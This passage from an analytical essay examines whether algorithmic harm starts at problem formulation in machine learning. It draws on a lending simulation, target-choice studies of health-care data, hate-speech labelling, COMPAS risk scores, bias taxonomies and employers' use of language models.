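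Participation in problem formulation is easier to find outside business. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, mostly public, civic or humanitarian. People took part most often in formulating the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in building the model. The catalogue includes only projects with documented participation, so it can't show how common the practice is, but it does show that Martin's proposal is workable where an organisation wants it.

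Martin's recent work tries to make the method easier to use. SYMBIOSIS, a platform Sethi and colleagues presented in 2025, collects published system dynamics models in a searchable repository. Its AI assistant explains the diagrams in plain language and turns a user's description of a problem into a new model. This could help developers who would never learn the notation. But Sethi and colleagues say they gave the assistant only "cursory tests", and they report no user trials with developers or community members.

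The repository also reintroduces the portability problem. Its models come from published research, and experts may have built some of them without involving the people affected. Even a model made by a community describes that community's problem at one time. A developer could ask the assistant why people miss hearings, get an answer based on a model of another city's courts, and design a risk score without talking to a defendant in either city.

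## Whether the harm starts at formulation or elsewhere

The health-care case showed that a badly chosen target can do harm even when a model predicts it well. Martin and colleagues made the same point with a simulation of lending. Bad records and poor model fitting don't affect the simulation, because the modellers set every number themselves.

### The lending simulation

Martin and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to increase its profits and give more people access to credit. A machine learning system finds two ways to do this. The lender can lower the credit score it requires, or it can give people with low scores longer to repay. The two groups of borrowers differ only in their probability of repaying a loan, which is 0.8 in Group A and 0.6 in Group B. This probability stands for everything that affects repayment, such as income and education. Both groups start with an average credit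 score of 550. The simulation covers 20 years, and the lender changes its policy at year 10.

Both policies raise profits by amounts that Martin and colleagues call "virtually indistinguishable", so a system designed only to maximize profit could select either one. But halving the required score widens the gap between the groups' average credit scores. Longer loans raise both groups' scores, and Group B gains more, though a gap remains.

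The difference comes from defaults, each of which sharply lowers a borrower's score. A lower threshold brings in more borrowers and therefore more defaults, particularly in Group B. With longer loans, fewer borrowers default each year, and borrowers' scores improve as they make their monthly payments. Suppose 1,000 people in Group B have loans and 400 of them will eventually default. About 80 will default each year if the loans last five years, compared with about 40 if they last ten.

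Martin and colleagues write that the lower threshold "appears to disadvantage" Group B. But they also report that the scores follow almost the same path if the lender changes nothing. Group B would have fallen behind anyway, so the simulation is weak evidence that the new policy does harm. It is better evidence that a lender that considers only profit can miss a policy that would help both groups at almost no cost to itself.

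The simulation may also make longer loans look better than they would be in practice. It keeps each group's probability of repayment fixed and assumes an average payment of $1,000 a month, so people with longer loans might pay more in total without any effect on their credit scores. Martin and colleagues ask whether the focus should be on credit scores or on financial well-being. A lender that switched its target from profit to credit scores could still overlook harm to borrowers.

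### How much the target changes

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of target choice using a partly synthetic copy of the health-care data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. It repeated the comparison of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets and found similar results. The 3% of patients ranked highest by each model accounted for similar shares of any one outcome, differing by less than five percentage points between models, but the share of those patients who were Black differed by more than ten.

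They also combined the three predictions into a weighted average:

score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + α₃ŷ₃

Each ŷ is a model's prediction for one target, and the weights α add up to 1. Selection depended on the weights for nearly 5% of patients. The researchers then used one target at a time and tried models slightly less accurate than the best one. This changed selection for just over 2% of patients when the target was total cost, and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. In these data, the choice of target affected more people than the choice between similarly accurate models.

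When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same whatever the weights, so many decisions didn't depend on the target. The study also compares formulation only with modelling, and doesn't measure the harm from poor data collection, biased labels or misuse.

A team can also check whether a finished model predicts what the team intended. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test. The developer lists one or more acceptable outcomes and one the model should not predict, such as race, then adjusts the scores to fit each outcome as closely as possible and compares the remaining errors. The model passes if its average error is larger for the unacceptable outcome than for every acceptable one, by more than chance would explain.

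Coston tried the test on a model that used law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which it predicted better than any of the acceptable outcomes for 91% of students. This may be partly because 93% of the students were white, so a guess of "white" was nearly always right. But a measure that doesn't depend on this imbalance gave a similar result. The model scored a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white student 89% of the time, but scored a student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63% of the time.

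Coston argues that after a failed test, developers should return to problem formulation and also ask whether the task suits prediction at all. This makes some claims about formulation testable. However, the test can detect a wrong target only if someone has already thought of it, and a team that believed spending reflects medical need would be unlikely to list spending as something to rule out.

### Hate speech and reoffending

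In their workshop paper, Martin and colleagues name health care, online content moderation and criminal justice as areas where machine learning has produced unfair outcomes. They analyse only the health-care case as a mistake in formulation, so the other two are a useful test of how far the argument extends.

On content moderation, they cite *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), in which Sap, Card and colleagues studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that paid online workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. Tweets that resembled African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, were more likely to have these labels. A model trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy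 was higher for the dialect, 94.3% against 87.5%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Much of this bias came from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 of the tweets. When the workers were not told a tweet's dialect, they said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions named the dialect, the share fell to 33.1%. The question stayed the same, so the improvement came from better labelling, not a new target.

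The experiment also gives Martin some support. Workers who weren't told the dialect found 26.9% of these tweets offensive to themselves but thought 42.5% could offend someone. Choosing between those two questions is part of choosing a target, and it changed the answers more than naming the dialect did. But these figures cover only tweets in African American English, and the broader question would probably raise the figure for other tweets too, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of question causes racial bias.

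For criminal justice, Martin and colleagues cite Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, who examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The company that developed COMPAS answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, using this equation:

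FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the proportion of a group who reoffend, and PPV is the proportion of defendants rated high risk who reoffend. FPR is the proportion of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and FNR is the proportion of reoffenders rated low risk. In the data, from a county in Florida, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups 60% of defendants rated high risk reoffend and the score misses 35% of reoffenders. The score would then wrongly rate 45% of Black non-reoffenders as high risk, but only 28% of white ones. More accurate scores would reduce these errors. But as long as p differs, no imperfect score can make PPV, FPR and FNR all equal across the two groups.

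Martin could reply that the problem lies in the prediction target, because the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova also acknowledges this, citing FBI figures that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, policing may explain some or all of the gap between 51% and 39%. Arrest data can't show whether the two groups actually reoffend at the same rate. If they do, a score that predicted reoffending itself could avoid the conflict, but if they don't, the conflict would remain even with a perfect measure of crime.

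Coston's test on COMPAS was also inconclusive. It did not establish that the score predicts re-arrest better than it identifies defendants under 25. The result for race narrowly missed the passing threshold.

A court could still reduce the harm by using the score differently. Chouldechova's analysis assumes that a high score brings a harsher penalty, but some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A wrong high-risk score would then do much less damage, although the equation would be unchanged. Martin could count this change as a better formulation, while others would call it a better use of the same model.

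### Could anything count against the claim?

A defender of Martin's argument can always blame an earlier choice, because every machine learning system has a task that someone chose. For example, someone decided that software should judge tweets without knowing who wrote them, or that it should predict arrests. If a harm "starts at formulation" whenever a different task would have avoided it, almost nothing could refute the claim, and it would give a team little idea of where to look for mistakes.

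The claim that harm starts at formulation is easier to test if it means that changing the formulation would reduce the harm. A researcher can change one stage of development, keep the others the same and see whether the harm shrinks. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for the prediction target, and Sap and colleagues did it for labelling. Changes at more than one stage may reduce the same harm, in which case the harm has no single root cause. That possibility fits Martin's earlier description of formulation as "a key source of bias" better than his later talk of "the root cause".

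Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use an invented example to show why the source matters. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, collects more pictures of women and solves the problem. A colleague's model underrates female job candidates, so he collects more data on women too, but nothing changes, because the model is learning from biased human ratings. They divide the sources of harm into six:

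- **Historical bias:** accurate data reflect conditions that the model should not reproduce.
- **Representation bias:** the data contain too few examples of some people or situations.
- **Measurement bias:** the chosen inputs or labels are poor proxies for what matters.
- **Aggregation bias:** one model covers groups that need different models.
- **Evaluation bias:** the test data or performance measure doesn't suit the intended use.
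- **Deployment bias:** people use or interpret the system inappropriately.

Representation bias provides the clearest counterexamples to the idea that most harms start at formulation. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled images, about 45% of them from the United States and only 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India and Pakistan than in Western ones. Naming what is in a picture seems a reasonable task for a model, and the shortage of Indian pictures is enough to explain the errors.

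Part of the disagreement is only about names. Suresh and Guttag's life cycle begins with data collection and includes the choice of a proxy in that stage, so the health-care error would count as a data problem in their scheme and a formulation problem in Martin's. *Notes on Problem Formulation in Machine Learning* (Amironesei, Denton and Hanna, 2021) extends formulation to include the choice of the metrics that a model optimises. Counts of harms by stage would therefore differ across the three schemes.

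The stages also overlap in practice. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they chose targets. Most started from the data they had and revised the target as they worked. One who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, then switched to kidney function because heart disease proved hard to predict. Several had fixed minimum standards for accuracy, while many were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing.

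This supports Martin's complaint that teams choose the problem to fit the available data. It also complicates his remedy, because a team may drop a target a month after patients helped choose it. The people affected would need a say each time the team changed the target.

Another of the data scientists gave up on a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease. Only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, but the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related fault in software that predicts acute heart problems from electrocardiograms. If researchers observe the outcome only for selected patients, the selection can make the outcome look more predictable than it is. The fault is a mismatch between target and data, so it doesn't belong neatly to either stage.

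The effect of a later mistake can also vary between datasets. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which even the most heavily biased labels made no significant difference to a measure of fairness on two datasets, one of them COMPAS. The damage was greater where the other inputs revealed more about which group a person belonged to. A general ranking of stages by harm would therefore be hard to defend.

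Martin's team has worked on the later stages. In 2023 Martin wrote that Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies, had used the team's knowledge of societal context to reduce bias in Perspective, its widely used toxicity classifier. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6%. Jigsaw used the team's approach in data preparation and evaluation, after the classifier's task had been set. Martin doesn't say how much the bias fell, but the example suggests that knowledge of society can help even when the problem isn't reformulated. He wants developers to use this knowledge at every stage, starting with problem understanding.

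### When the user sets the task

Martin's 2020 papers describe companies that build a product to solve a particular problem. But the developer of a large language model trains it to continue text and give answers that people rate highly, and lets users choose many of the final tasks. For example, an employer can paste in a job application and ask how good a salesperson the applicant would be.

In this case the employer formulates the problem, perhaps without noticing. With older software, someone had to choose a target, such as sales figures, before training could begin, but a language model can rate an applicant as "good" without anyone defining the word. The employer's causal theory then stays unstated, and the rating may also depend on associations the model learned from its training text. The employer also doesn't have to gather past records, and so loses a chance to discover, as the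 coeliac researcher did, that the available evidence covers the wrong people.

A bad result here would probably count as deployment bias in Suresh and Guttag's scheme, since the employer is misusing a finished model. On Martin's account it would be a formulation error. With general-purpose models, misusing the model and misformulating the problem can be the same event, so it is even harder to say at which stage a harm began.

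Developers still make choices that affect every use. For example, they write instructions for the people who rate a model's answers, and Sap and colleagues' experiment shows how much the wording of a question can change ratings. But a developer can't invite everyone affected by uses it hasn't foreseen. Much of the participation that Martin recommends would have to happen at the employer, which may know little about machine learning and have no reason to think it is developing anything.

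The employer does have the advantage of being able to reformulate the problem by rewriting a prompt. It could also use Coston's test, which requires a model's scores and people's later outcomes but no access to the training process. For example, it could ask for the probability that each applicant will sell more than the median, then check a year later whether the answers predicted sales better than they predicted gender. But it would have sales figures only for the applicants it hired, so the test could not show whether the model had wrongly rejected the others.
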